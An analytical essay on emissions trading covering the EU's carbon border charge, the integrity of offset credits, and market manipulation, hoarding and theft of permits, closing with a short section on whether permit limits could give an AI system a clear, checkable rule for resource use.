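Free allowances keep steel mills in Europe, but they leave steel underpriced and governments lose auction revenue. They also protect exports, which a charge on imports does not.

A wider cap is the best remedy if governments can agree on one, because it deals with every kind of leakage within its borders. The EU and the UK are negotiating a link between their carbon markets, according to A&O Shearman.

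A border charge needs no foreign government's consent, but it does little about the fuel price problem. In the twelve models, it reduced average leakage only from 12 per cent to 8. Like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, it may lead other countries to adopt limits, since a government that prices carbon at home keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU.

### How the EU calculates its border charge

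The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must surrender certificates for the carbon dioxide emitted in making these goods. The number they owe is roughly

*Q*(*e* − *f* × *b*) − *D*/*P*.

Here *Q* is the tonnes imported, *e* is the emissions per tonne, *b* is the EU's benchmark for free allowances, and *f* is the share of that benchmark that EU producers still get free. *D* is the carbon price already paid abroad, in euros, and *P* is the price of a certificate.

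Suppose a company imports 1,000 tonnes of steel with emissions of 2 tonnes each, and the foreign mill has paid €10,000 in carbon tax at home. The benchmark is 1.4 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel, and in 2026 EU mills receive free allowances for 97.5 per cent of that. Deducting the same amount from the shipment's 2,000 tonnes of emissions leaves 635 tonnes, each requiring one certificate. At €80 per certificate, the foreign tax offsets 125 of these, so the importer owes 510, which cost €40,800. Once EU mills get no free allowances, the same shipment will require 1,875 certificates, costing €150,000. Current law ends free allocation in 2034, but the Commission has proposed 2038.

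Importers may use a mill's verified emissions or a default value for its country, according to Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* (2026). This choice favours dirty mills. If the national average is 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, a mill that emits 1.6 will pay for verification and one that emits 2.6 will use the default. The EU therefore adds a mark-up to the average, but a mark-up of 10 per cent would count the dirtier mill's emissions as only 2.2 tonnes instead of 2.6.

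### The first year

The charge has applied to imports since 1 January 2026, but nobody has paid it yet. *The CBAM Definitive Phase* (Delsuax, 2026) explains that certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027 and that importers must surrender the first ones by 30 September. A certificate for goods imported in the first quarter of 2026 will cost €75.36, and Argus Media's *CBAM certificate price at €75.28/t CO2e in 2Q26* (2026) gives a price of €75.28 for the second quarter.

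The customs system worked smoothly at launch. SteelOrbis' *CBAM implementation begins smoothly* (2026) reports that in the first week more than 12,000 companies applied for authorisation and customs computers validated 10,483 declarations. Iron and steel made up 98 per cent of the tonnage. Companies that import 50 tonnes or less a year of most covered goods are exempt. The EU expects this to exclude 90 per cent of importers while still covering 99 per cent of the emissions.

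In November the European Commission set rules for deducting foreign carbon prices from the charge importers pay under CBAM, the EU's carbon border levy. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* lists Turkey, China and India among the countries whose systems count, but importers can deduct only what producers paid after free allowances and refunds. A typical Chinese steel mill gets nearly all its allowances free, so the deduction will probably be small.

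The charge also created a new route for leakage. A European maker of metal furniture pays more for steel, while a foreign competitor can make furniture from uncharged steel and sell it in the EU. On 1 December, Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 more kinds of goods from 2028, most of them made largely of steel or aluminium. This would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion, according to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*.

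The same deal targets resource shuffling. Suppose a foreign company has a clean mill that emits 0.4 tonnes per tonne of steel and a dirty one that emits 2. Each makes a million tonnes a year and sends half to the EU. If the company instead sends the EU all the clean steel and none of the dirty, the emissions subject to the charge fall from 1.2 million tonnes to 400,000, but the two mills still emit 2.4 million.

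Before the deal, the Council wanted importers of high-risk goods to prove that no harmful shuffling had taken place. Parliament wanted to apply national default values to such goods from the start (Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026)). Default values remove an exporter's incentive to send the cleanest steel, but also the reward for building a cleaner mill.

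### What exporting countries object to

Russia has challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which set up a panel on 25 September. WTO rules generally forbid members to treat the same product differently based on its country of origin, but two identical steel bars can carry different charges. The EU maintains that the charge is an environmental measure, designed to be even-handed and to comply with WTO rules (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026). Its best argument is that the charge depends on emissions, but national default values weaken this argument because a clean mill without verified figures pays for its country's average emissions.

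Russia also calls the EU's free allowances an illegal export subsidy. Garg (2026) explains in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* that the EU decides which sectors need them partly by how much they trade, including exports. The border charge already deducts an amount for free allowances, so importers do not pay for emissions that are free for EU producers. But that deduction does not help a foreign mill competing with European steel in a third country.

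India and 17 other WTO members have reserved the right to take part in the case. A final ruling may never come, because the WTO's appeal body has not functioned since 2019. Swissinfo's *La OMC crea un panel para dirimir la disputa UE-Rusia* reports that the EU at first refused to consult Russia because of the war in Ukraine, but has said it will participate in the panel's proceedings.

India's main objection is about fairness. Its trade minister, Piyush Goyal, contrasts Europe's large historical emissions with the low share produced by India, which has about 17 per cent of the world's people (Financial Express' *Why Piyush Goyal says EU’s carbon rules could make European industries uncompetitive* (2026)). The EU replies that importers pay the same carbon price as its own producers and can deduct what exporters have paid at home. That addresses unequal treatment of companies, but not which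 countries should pay for a problem that Europe did more to cause. The EU would answer the objection better by using some of the revenue to help poorer countries build cleaner plants.

The EU has also promised to give India any flexibility in the rules that it gives other countries, according to Mint's *EU carbon tax is ‘inviting disaster’, says Piyush Goyal* (2026). This may not help small buyers much. The head of Chandan Steel, an Indian producer, told the German newspaper taz in *Mogelpackung aus Brüssel* that some European customers who used to order one or two containers had stopped buying because of the extra cost and paperwork.

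## Do offset credits keep the cap intact?

Many schemes let companies exceed the cap if they pay someone outside it to emit less. The company buys an offset credit, which is supposed to represent one tonne of emissions avoided by a project such as a wind farm or a protected forest, and surrenders it instead of a permit. If the project really avoided that tonne, the climate is no worse off.

Suppose the cap is 100 tonnes, and users emit 120 tonnes, surrendering 100 permits and 20 credits to cover them. If the offset projects saved 20 tonnes, net emissions are 100 tonnes. If they saved only 5, net emissions are 115 tonnes, although every user has complied.

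A project earns

credits = baseline − measured emissions,

where the baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the project. Suppose a brickworks installs better kilns and then emits 30 tonnes. With a baseline of 50 tonnes it earns 20 credits, but if it would have emitted only 35 with the old kilns, it saved 5. An inspector can check the 30 tonnes against fuel bills. Nobody can ever measure the 35, because it describes something that didn't happen. Small errors in the baseline also matter a lot. Overstating the 35 tonnes by a tenth would raise the brickworks' credits from 5 to 8.5.

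Unlike buyers in most markets, buyers of offset credits have little reason to check what they buy, because a worthless credit covers a tonne of emissions as well as a good one does. Buyer and seller therefore both gain from a generous baseline. The seller also usually pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

### Why projects save less than they claim

A saving is additional if it would not have happened without the money from credits. Developers often have to show this with a financial analysis, but they know much more about their own costs and plans than the officials who read it.

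Suppose developers are planning 100 equal wind farms. Sixty would be profitable without credits, ten would be profitable only with them, and thirty would lose money either way. If officials can't tell the farms apart, the sixty and the ten all apply, and six out of seven credits go to farms that would have been built anyway. Lowering the credit price raises that share, because it drives away some of the ten and none of the sixty.

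Forests add two more problems. A tree stores carbon only until it burns, rots or is cut down, while much of the carbon dioxide from a power station stays in the air for centuries. And when one landowner stops logging, timber buyers may go to another, which is a form of leakage. California's forest rules deduct 20 per cent for this, which the offset researcher Barbara Haya considers much too low.

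### Wind farms in India

The Clean Development Mechanism, created under the Kyoto Protocol, let rich countries buy credits from projects in developing ones. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) estimated how many of these credits went to Indian wind farms that didn't need the support. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, they collected data on 1,346 farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered for credits.

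They looked for registered wind farms that should have been more profitable than farms investors had built without credits. Suppose a company built a farm without credits on a site with moderate wind. The owner of a second farm of the same size, with stronger wind and an equally good connection to the grid, would presumably have built it without credits too. At least 52 per cent of the credits went to farms of this kind. The true share could be higher, since they counted only farms that should clearly have been more profitable than one built without credits. They could also have wrongly counted some farms whose owners faced obstacles that don't appear in the data, such as trouble getting a loan.

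LSE calculated that the same rate across the whole mechanism would have added 6.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. That is a large extrapolation from one technology in one country. But the problem has outlasted the old mechanism, because China's and India's newer schemes allow offsets under similar rules, as VoxDev notes.

### Forests and their comparison areas

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Thales West and colleagues examined 26 projects in six tropical countries that sold credits for preventing deforestation. For each project they built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of unprotected areas whose forest loss had closely followed the project area's before the project began. They used the mixture's forest loss after that point as the baseline.

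Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. The researchers had enough information on 18 of the projects to compare their estimates with the developers' forecasts. The developers expected these 18 to earn 89 million credits by 2020, and the researchers judged that 5.4 million, about 6 per cent, represented real savings.

Verra, the main certifier of such projects, replied that the comparison areas did not reflect local conditions. Scientists led by Edward Mitchard, who had co-founded a company that maps forests for carbon projects, made a similar criticism and also argued that the global tree-cover maps West's team used are unreliable in some kinds of forest. These are reasonable doubts about the figure for any single project, since a control area without a nearby road or a land dispute may face much less pressure to clear the forest. They are less convincing as a defence of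 the credits, because the developers' baselines also relied on comparison areas, which the developers had chosen themselves.

Some projects do seem to protect trees. In 2022 Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues compared 40 projects with similar patches of forest and found 47 per cent less deforestation inside the projects in their first five years. But many of the projects were in places where little forest was disappearing, so even a large percentage reduction saved few trees. In 2023 Verra adopted a new method under which it sets baselines from deforestation across a whole region and allocates them by local risk, so developers no longer choose their own.

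California had already taken that choice away, but developers found another way to gain. Under its rules, forests earn credits for holding more carbon than a regional average. Suppose forests in a region's wet valleys hold 150 tonnes an acre and those on its dry slopes hold 50, for an average of 100. The owner of a wet valley earns 50 credits an acre for promising to keep the trees, even with no plan to cut them. The owner of a dry slope earns nothing and stays out, so the forests in the programme hold more carbon than the regional average, even though that average is correct.

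Grayson Badgley and colleagues tested for this in a 2022 article by recalculating the averages from forests with the same mix of species as each project. They found that California had issued 30 million credits too many, 29 per cent of those they examined, worth about $410 million. The state's regulator rejected the finding and defended its averages, which it had adopted after public consultation. Standard averages stop developers from inventing a baseline, but developers can still choose land that is already above the average.

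### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Destroying it is cheap, and under the Kyoto rules each tonne destroyed earned 11,700 credits. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant and 300 tonnes of HFC-23. Burning the waste earns it 3.51 million credits, worth €35 million at €10 each. If its engineers improve the process and halve the waste, the factory loses half that income.

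Lambert Schneider reported in 2011 that some factories in the Clean Development Mechanism had produced less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits for it. The mechanism had credited HFC-23 only up to 3 per cent of refrigerant production, and it later cut the limit to 1 per cent. In 2015 Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported that after such limits disappeared in Russia, factories earning credits for destroying HFC-23 and another potent gas, sulfur hexafluoride (SF₆), raised their production of waste gas to record levels. The EU stopped accepting credits from HFC-23 projects in 2013.

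### How many credits are real?

Benedict Probst and colleagues combined the evidence across project types in a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*. They used 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects and 51 studies of similar activities that earned no credits. The credited projects accounted for almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all those issued.

| Project type | Estimated share of credits that were real |
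|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆ | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China and India | No significant saving |
| Improved forest management in the US | No significant saving |
| All together | Less than 16% |

HFC-23 does best despite the scandal because factories had almost no other reason to destroy the gas. Most of these credits date from older rules, so the overall figure is a poor forecast for a new scheme with different rules. It is still a strong reason to distrust a new scheme until someone has tested it independently.

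### Can better rules fix the problem?

A regulator can set baselines deliberately low, or discount credits by issuing fewer than a project claims. In the first example, issuing one credit for every four tonnes claimed would have matched credits to real reductions. But discounting also changes which projects apply. Suppose credits sell for €30 and a genuine project costs €20 for each tonne it saves. If it earns one credit for every two tonnes, its income is only €15 a tonne, so nobody builds it. A project that would have happened anyway still earns €15 for each tonne it claims, at no extra cost. Unless the credit price rises enough, discounting drives out genuine projects first.

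Limits on the use of credits bound the damage from bad ones, though they don't make credits more accurate. California lets companies cover up to 6 per cent of their emissions with credits between 2026 and 2030. If those credits represented no real cut in emissions, companies could exceed a cap of 100 tonnes by about 6.4 tonnes. A 2025 California law also requires the regulator to remove one allowance from the cap for each credit used. This keeps the capped companies' total at 100 tonnes regardless of the credits' quality, but it also means that credits no longer let companies as a group emit more.

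Insurance pools cover carbon lost to fires and later logging. Each project puts some of its credits into a common pool, and the regulator cancels credits from the pool when stored carbon escapes. In a second 2022 article, Badgley and colleagues estimated that wildfires in the first ten years of California's programme had used up at least 95 per cent of the credits its pool had set aside for a century of fires. The UN's new rules for cookstove projects, which claim to save trees from becoming firewood, set a standard contribution of 20 per cent for risks such as logging and add a further share for natural risks. A country with suitable forest policies can cut the 20 per cent contribution by up to two thirds, so the lowest total is about 9 per cent, according to UA.News' *UN introduces carbon credit reserve for clean cookstove projects*.

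The strictest remedy is to credit only carbon that a company takes from the air and stores permanently, for example by pumping it deep underground. The baseline is then close to zero, since hardly anyone would do this without being paid. A meter on the pipe measures how much carbon is stored, though the operator still has to subtract emissions from the energy it uses. The EU's proposed 250 million allowances for domestic removals follow this approach, but such credits are expensive. In February 2026, credits for household devices such as stoves cost $1.80 a tonne, while credits for American biochar, a charcoal that keeps carbon in the soil, cost $150, according to S&P Global's *UN greenlights first credits under Article 6.4 from Myanmar cookstove project* (2026).

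### The Paris Agreement's first credits

Article 6.4 of the 2015 Paris Agreement created a successor to the Clean Development Mechanism. The Supervisory Body that runs it approved its first credits on 26 February 2026, for a project that distributes efficient cookstoves in Myanmar with South Korean partners. The project received 58,428 credits for January 2021 to May 2022. UNFCCC's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that this was about 40 per cent fewer than the old rules would have given. The body's chair said this ensured that each credit represented a real tonne.

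Critics dispute that. Two campaign groups, Plan 1.5 and Carbon Market Watch, worked with Berkeley researchers and estimated that the old mechanism may have given the project more than 14 times too many credits, according to Down To Earth's *First UN carbon credits under Paris Agreement face scrutiny* (2026). A later estimate for the new credits is seven times too many, so they would represent only about 8,300 tonnes. Errors of this size are easy to make with cookstoves because the saving depends on how much wood families used to burn, how often they use the new stove and how much of the wood would have grown back. If a developer doubles each of three such figures, the number of credits rises eightfold.

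The Myanmar project also operated mostly under military rule, and auditors could not visit it safely. According to Down To Earth's *130 civil society groups urge UN to suspend first carbon credits* (2026), the auditors relied on 22 online interviews to verify the project, which had handed out nearly a million stoves. In October the civil society groups asked the Supervisory Body to suspend the credits and order an independent investigation.

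The mechanism had produced little else by then. At its July meeting, the body considered no issuance requests and postponed several reviews because of a "lack of practical implementation experience" (UNFCCC, *Twenty-second meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2026)). By April, developers had notified it of 1,140 possible projects, but only 21 had fully moved across from the old mechanism (Climate Focus (2026)). The first credits calculated with entirely new methods were not expected until early 2027, according to Carbon Pulse's *CFEL25*.

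Old projects under the Clean Development Mechanism could supply far more credits. Fastmarkets' *Article 6.4* estimates that up to 980 million could transfer, although host countries had approved only 128 million at the time. Governments can also trade reductions directly with each other under a separate part of Article 6. Climate Focus' *Carbon Markets 2026 H1* (2026) reports that, across all of Article 6, governments had issued about 63 million units and transferred 28 million by the end of June 2026.

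When a country sells a reduction under these rules, it has to add the tonnes back to its own accounts so that two countries don't count the same reduction. This doesn't correct a bad baseline. A country whose target is above its expected emissions can also sell reductions without having to make up for them, as Russia and Ukraine could under Kyoto.

### Should the EU buy credits again?

The credits that European companies used until 2020 added to the surplus of allowances that held down the carbon price, and the EU has not accepted such credits since. In March 2026 it amended its climate law to let international credits count towards its emissions target from 2036, up to 5 per cent of its 1990 emissions, so a 90 per cent target could be met with a domestic cut of only 85 per cent (Renewable Matter (2026)).

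The Commission's July proposal would use up to 260 million credits between 2036 and 2040. Mondaq's *International Carbon Credits Under The Proposed EU ETS Revision* (2026) explains that companies would still have to surrender allowances. The Commission would set aside up to 260 million allowances and auction them to buy credits, and the cap would fall more slowly to make room for these allowances. If an allowance sold for €80 and a credit cost €20, auctioning 65 million allowances would pay for all 260 million credits. Any allowances left over would support industrial projects.

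The main argument for the plan is that it lowers costs. If the last tonne costs €150 to avoid at a European cement works and €20 at a landfill in Ghana, paying for the cut in Ghana saves €130 and brings investment to a poorer country. Renewable Matter reports that the official aim is to ease the pressure on steel, cement and chemicals. A single public buyer should also be harder to fool than thousands of companies that only need a valid certificate, although the Commission will be under pressure to find enough credits to justify lowering the cap more slowly.

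The EEB, a network of environmental groups, calls the plan international credits "through the backdoor" and argues that such credits often lack integrity. If only 16 per cent of the 260 million credits were real, as in the projects Probst's team reviewed, the EU would have paid for about 42 million tonnes of savings and allowed about 218 million tonnes of emissions that nothing offset. The Commission promises stricter criteria than the UN's, but it must report on the market by January 2033, when credits from the new methods will have a record of about six years. The faster cap should be the default unless independent studies have shown that the credits are sound.

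In mid-November, Ireland suggested linking the cap more closely to expected purchases of credits. Bloomberg's *Ireland Floats EU Carbon Reform Tweaks to Advance Divisive Talks* describes six ranges of purchases, each with its own yearly reduction in the cap, from 1.7 per cent for the largest purchases to 2.7 per cent for the smallest. This would be an improvement because the EU would not loosen the cap for credits it did not expect to buy. But Ireland also proposed a pilot phase from 2031 to 2035 in which companies might be allowed to use credits to meet some of their own obligations. That would bring back the buyers who gain most from cheap credits and lose nothing if the emission savings are not real.

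## Can permits be cornered, hoarded or stolen?

A worthless offset credit lets emissions exceed the cap even if everyone trades honestly. A trader who corners the market in valid permits can't create more of them, but usually makes the cap more expensive to meet.

### When one holder can move the price

The rule that the initial allocation does not affect the cost of meeting a cap applies only when no permit holder is large enough to move the price. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, analyzed the case in which one holder is that large.

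Suppose firm B in the earlier example is replaced by many small firms that accept the market price. Firm A and the small firms each emit 100 tonnes, and the cap is 120. If A cuts *a* tonnes and the small firms together cut *b*, their marginal costs are *a* euros and 3*b* euros per tonne. The cheapest outcome is still for A to cut 60 tonnes and the small firms 20, at a permit price of €60.

If A starts with 75 permits, it would sell 35 of them in a competitive market. But every permit it sells lowers the price of all of them by €3. Once A has sold 20, the price is €105, and another sale would bring in only €105 − 20 × €3 = €45. Cutting another tonne to free that permit would also cost A €45, so it stops at 20.

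If A starts with 5 permits, it has to buy more, and each one it buys raises the price by €3. It therefore buys 20 instead of 35. The price is then only €15, but one more permit would cost A €15 + 20 × €3 = €75, as much as cutting another tonne itself.

| A's initial permits | A's trade | Price | A cuts | Small firms cut | Total cost of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | €60 | 60 | 20 | €2,400 |
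| 75 | Sells 20 | €105 | 45 | 35 | €2,850 |
| 5 | Buys 20 | €15 | 75 | 5 | €2,850 |

Emissions are 120 tonnes in every row. Either way A gains about €790 from its restraint, and the small firms lose about €1,240.

Hahn's result suggests giving A exactly the 40 permits it would use in a competitive market, so that it has no reason to trade. Montero (2009) observes in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* that regulators rarely know enough about a firm's costs to do this, and that politics would keep them from adjusting the allocation even if they knew enough.

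### Profiting from expensive permits

A large firm may also want permits to be expensive because its competitors need them. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) argued that such a firm would buy more permits, or sell fewer, than it would if it only wanted to comply cheaply. Suppose a cement maker emits half a tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement and its rivals emit one tonne. If it drives up the permit price by €10, its own costs rise by €5 per tonne of cement and theirs by €10. If the price of cement also rises by €10, it earns €5 more on every tonne it sells.

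Montero doubts that anyone could detect this motive from trading records. Selling permits to rivals lets them produce more, which gives a firm a reason to sell fewer. But the firm also has reasons to sell more, because rivals that can expand will buy more permits before the permit price falls, and restricting its own output leaves it with more permits to sell. In his numerical example these effects cancel out, and the firm trades as many permits as it would in Hahn's model.

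A power company can gain from expensive permits without harming any rival, because they also raise the price of electricity. Hintermann (2015), in *Market power in emission permit markets*, shows that this defeats Hahn's remedy. The company wants a higher permit price whenever its free permits exceed

permits it uses − *k* × electricity it sells,

where *k* is the rise in the electricity price for each €1 rise in the permit price. Suppose a company sells 100 million megawatt-hours, emits 60 million tonnes, and *k* is €0.50. The threshold is 60 − 50 = 10 million permits. If the company gets 40 million free, it has to buy 20 million, so a €1 rise in the permit price costs it €20 million. But the same rise brings in €50 million from electricity customers.

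### Hoarding or saving?

A company that banks permits because it expects a tighter cap also keeps them off the market, and it can profit even if it is small. A dominant holder keeps back more permits than the expected scarcity would justify, because each one it sells lowers the price it gets for the rest.

Montero reports a simulation in which a large company and many small ones have identical costs and a stock of spare permits to use up before a tighter limit takes effect. If the large company starts with the whole stock, the opening price is 55 per cent above the competitive level, and total costs are 28 per cent higher. If it starts with none of the stock, it can push the price down by only about 4 per cent, because the small companies know it will have to buy more later and refuse to sell cheaply. Total costs then rise by 7 per cent.

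By this reasoning, the American sulfur dioxide market seems to have been largely free of manipulation. Four companies received 43 per cent of the allowances for 1995–99, but they bought heavily from 2000, and total emissions stayed close to the levels a competitive market would have produced.

The EU's trial phase gives more reason for suspicion. Hintermann examined the ten power companies with the highest emissions. Six at times held more allowances than they needed for the entire phase, although unused allowances became worthless when it ended. A company betting on a late price rise should have arranged to sell at the end, but most were still acquiring allowances then.

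Some companies may have bought extra allowances as insurance against unexpectedly high emissions. Hintermann could test this for four companies by forecasting their remaining emissions. Caution could explain the surpluses at E.ON and EDF, but RWE and Vattenfall held more than they would have needed in 95 per cent of his forecasts. He does not regard this as conclusive proof of hoarding, because outsiders cannot observe why the companies bought allowances. If they did hoard, electricity customers probably paid for it, but emissions did not rise, because allowances that expire unused lower total emissions.

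### The Los Angeles price spike

The nitrogen oxide market around Los Angeles, known as RECLAIM, began in 1994 under the South Coast Air Quality Management District (AQMD). Each credit covered one pound of emissions in a particular year, and companies could not save it for later years. Credits exceeded emissions for the first few years, so credits were cheap and few power stations installed pollution controls.

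In 2000 a drought reduced hydroelectric power from the Northwest, and old gas-fired plants in Los Angeles had to run much harder. They bought credits for 4,450 tons that year for $111.7 million, according to South Coast AQMD's *Progress Report on Installation of NOx Control Equipment at RECLAIM Facilities* (2003). South Coast AQMD's *Annual RECLAIM Audit Report for 2000 Compliance Year* (2002) shows that the average price of credits for the current year rose from $1,827 a ton in 1999 to $45,609 in 2000. It peaked at $124,000 a ton in February 2001.

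Scarcity explains much of the spike. EPA's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002) attributes it to demand for electricity, deregulation of the power market and a supply of credits that had been shrinking every year. Power companies could pass the cost on to their customers, so they kept buying at prices other industries couldn't afford. Several factories stopped production because they made more money by selling their credits.

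Kolstad and Wolak argue in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices* (2003) that some power companies also wanted credits to be expensive. California paid every power station the highest accepted bid. Suppose a company generates 1,000 megawatt-hours outside Los Angeles, where it needs no credits, and 100 from an old plant in the city that emits 2 pounds per megawatt-hour. If credits rise by $5 a pound, the company pays $1,000 more for them. If it can then justify raising the old plant's bid by $10 per megawatt-hour, and that bid sets the price for the whole state, it earns another $11,000 on its 1,100 megawatt-hours.

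Kolstad and Wolak found that companies with plants both inside and outside the area paid 21 to 27 per cent more than other buyers for 2000 credits, and 25 to 30 per cent more for 2001 credits. They had paid normal prices for earlier years' credits. The costs implied by power companies' bids also rose one for one with fuel costs, but less than one for one with credit costs. Montero offers a more mundane explanation for the high prices: companies rushing to deliver electricity bargained badly. He admits that this does not quite fit the evidence from the bids.

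Emissions in 2000 exceeded the total allocation by more than 5 per cent, mainly because some plants failed to obtain enough credits. The shortage therefore raised total emissions, which price manipulation alone would not have done. Under South Coast AQMD's *Executive Order 01-03* (2001), large power plants that had used up their credits could keep emitting for a fee of $7.50 a pound. In May 2001 the regulator took these plants out of the market and required them to install controls. By early 2003, credits for 2002 cost less than $1 a pound on average.

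### Funds and water brokers

When the price of an EU allowance rose from about €33 to about €80 during 2021, some governments, including Poland's, blamed speculators. The European Securities and Markets Authority examined the trading data and reported in March 2022 that it had found no major deficiencies in the market. Banks did much of the financial trading on behalf of power companies. A power company that sells electricity a year ahead wants to fix the price of its allowances at the same time, so a bank buys them now and agrees to deliver them later. Investment funds held too small a share of positions to corner the market, though they may have moved the price on particular days.

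In 2021, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission reported on water trading in the Murray-Darling Basin, which averaged about A$1.8 billion a year. Irrigators had accused investors who owned water but no farms of hoarding it during drought. The commission did not find that investors had manipulated prices, but the rules were so weak and the records so poor that misconduct would have been hard to detect. Brokers could act for both buyer and seller, or trade against their own clients, without telling them. Many prices in the records were missing or wrong.

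The 2023 law that removed the limit on government water purchases also banned market manipulation and strengthened the rules on insider trading. It provided for a compulsory code requiring brokers to disclose conflicts of interest and protect clients' money. These rules make brokerage more expensive, which matters most for small trades. They do not stop an investor from holding water in the hope of a drought. There is a case for allowing this, since the investor carries water from a wet year into a dry one, but it becomes harmful if one investor holds enough to set the price.

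### Tax fraud and stolen allowances

In Europe's largest carbon crimes, in 2008 and 2009, criminals used allowances to steal value-added tax (VAT). They used allowances because these are valuable and can cross a border in seconds, and the fraud did not depend on scarcity. Suppose a trader buys €1 million of allowances from another EU country, free of VAT, and sells them at home for €1 million plus 20 per cent tax. The trader should pass the €200,000 to the government but disappears with it. The buyer, who may be honest, reclaims €200,000 from the government as usual. An accomplice can then export the allowances and start again.

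In late 2009 the EU's police agency, Europol, estimated that VAT fraud in allowance trading had cost taxpayers about €5 billion over 18 months, and suspected that it accounted for up to 90 per cent of trading in some countries. Governments ended most of the fraud by exempting allowances from VAT or making the buyer account for the tax, so that the seller never receives it. The fraud made trading volumes meaningless but did not increase emissions.

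Other criminals stole the allowances themselves. The email fraud behind the English ruling on stolen allowances was one of several attacks on national registries. In November 2010, thieves took 1.6 million allowances from the Romanian branch of the cement company Holcim. In January 2011, after a bomb threat emptied the offices of the Czech registry, someone moved 475,000 allowances out of a trading company's account. The Commission suspended transfers in every national registry, in some cases for months.

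A single EU registry replaced the national ones in 2012. It requires a second person to approve most transfers, and it delays many of them to give victims of theft time to object. The delay inconveniences honest traders only slightly, because most trade futures contracts and need to move allowances only occasionally.

Theft is less serious than reusing a spent permit, because a stolen allowance still covers only one tonne. In 2010 Hungary sold about 2 million international offset credits that its companies had already surrendered. Kyoto's rules allowed the sale, but some of the credits reappeared on a European exchange, where they were no longer valid. If a company had managed to surrender one again, that credit would have covered two tonnes. Registries therefore have to keep a permanent record of surrendered permits.

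### What the safeguards cost

A holding limit stops anyone from accumulating too many permits. California's carbon market lets each company hold up to 2.5 million allowances plus 2.5 per cent of the amount by which the yearly cap exceeds 25 million. Under a cap of 265 million, the limit is 8.5 million. There are some exemptions for allowances a company needs to cover its own emissions. Holding limits also slow the consolidation of fishing quota.

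In Hahn's example, the dominant seller keeps 55 permits, so a holding limit of 40 would restore the cheapest outcome. But the regulator would need to know A's costs to choose that number, and the limit would not restrain a dominant buyer, which holds too few permits. A tight limit also prevents large emitters from saving permits for a stricter cap, and companies can evade it through subsidiaries unless regulators trace who controls each account.

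Position reporting helps with that, but it takes staff time on both sides, and publishing the reports too quickly can reveal a company's plans to its competitors. Los Angeles still required faster disclosure of trades after its price spike.

Auctions prevent anyone from starting with a large stock, but they can still favour a large buyer. Montero points out that such a firm could stay away from the auction, let small firms buy the permits cheaply and then hold back its demand when it buys from them. His remedy is a rebate that leaves each bidder paying only what its permits would have been worth to others. If the regulator auctions all 120 permits in the example, A should get 40. Without a limit, the small firms would emit only 100 tonnes, so A's first 20 permits cost them nothing, and its next 20 force them to make cuts costing €600. A therefore pays €600 instead of €2,400 and has no reason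 to bid less than the permits are worth to it. The public gives up €1,800 of revenue, and the largest rebate goes to the firm with the most market power.

A price ceiling can lower A's price even if the regulator sells no extra permits. Suppose the regulator promises to sell them at €90. If A charges more, the small firms will buy from the regulator, so A sells them 25 permits at €90 instead of 20 at €105. The total cost of cuts falls from €2,850 to €2,600, and emissions stay at 120 tonnes. But if permits are expensive because cuts are difficult, users buy the extra permits and total use exceeds the cap.

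A price floor limits how far a dominant buyer can push the price down at auction. It also makes users pay more when cuts turn out to be easy. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, estimated in 2025 that withholding some of California's allowances whenever auction prices were low would have raised nearly $1.5 billion in 2023–24. Emitters would have paid this money, which the state could have spent on electricity customers and climate programmes. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2022) propose in *Quantities with Prices* that more permits be auctioned as the price rises, instead of relying on a single floor or ceiling. Hoarding permits would then raise the price less, but the total number of permits would no longer be fixed in advance.

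If the regulator fills a reserve with permits from under the cap, the total stays fixed, but users face a tighter limit in ordinary years and the reserve can run out in a long shortage. The EU's reserve releases 75 million allowances if the average price over six months exceeds 2.4 times its average over the previous two years. But the reserve's ordinary rules can worsen the effect of hoarding. If a fund buys 10 million allowances and companies cut their emissions to make up for it, those 10 million still count as in circulation. When circulation is high, the reserve withholds more allowances from auction, which pushes the price up further.

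## Would permits give an AI a definite line?

Under a permit system, a boundary-respecting AI would never cause a capped resource to be used beyond the permits held for that use. Before emitting a tonne or pumping a megalitre, it would compare what it has already used with the permits shown in the registry. This duty may be useful, but it is limited, because a company can stay within its permits and still corner the market in them.

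Anyone who can see the meter and the registry can check that comparison. The rule also limits the sum of many small harms, which a rule about skin and lungs could not do. The AI does not have to estimate the harm of each tonne, because the authority made that judgement when it set the cap. This matters more for AI than for people, since a developer can run many copies of one model. If each of 1,000 copies reasons that its own tonne does no noticeable harm, all 1,000 will emit one. Permits still limit their total emissions, because copying an AI does not copy its permits.

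A limit built into an AI could also work where a fine fails. If an extra tonne earns a company €300, a €100 fine plus €80 for an allowance will not deter it. An AI that treats the limit as fixed would not weigh the fine against the profit.

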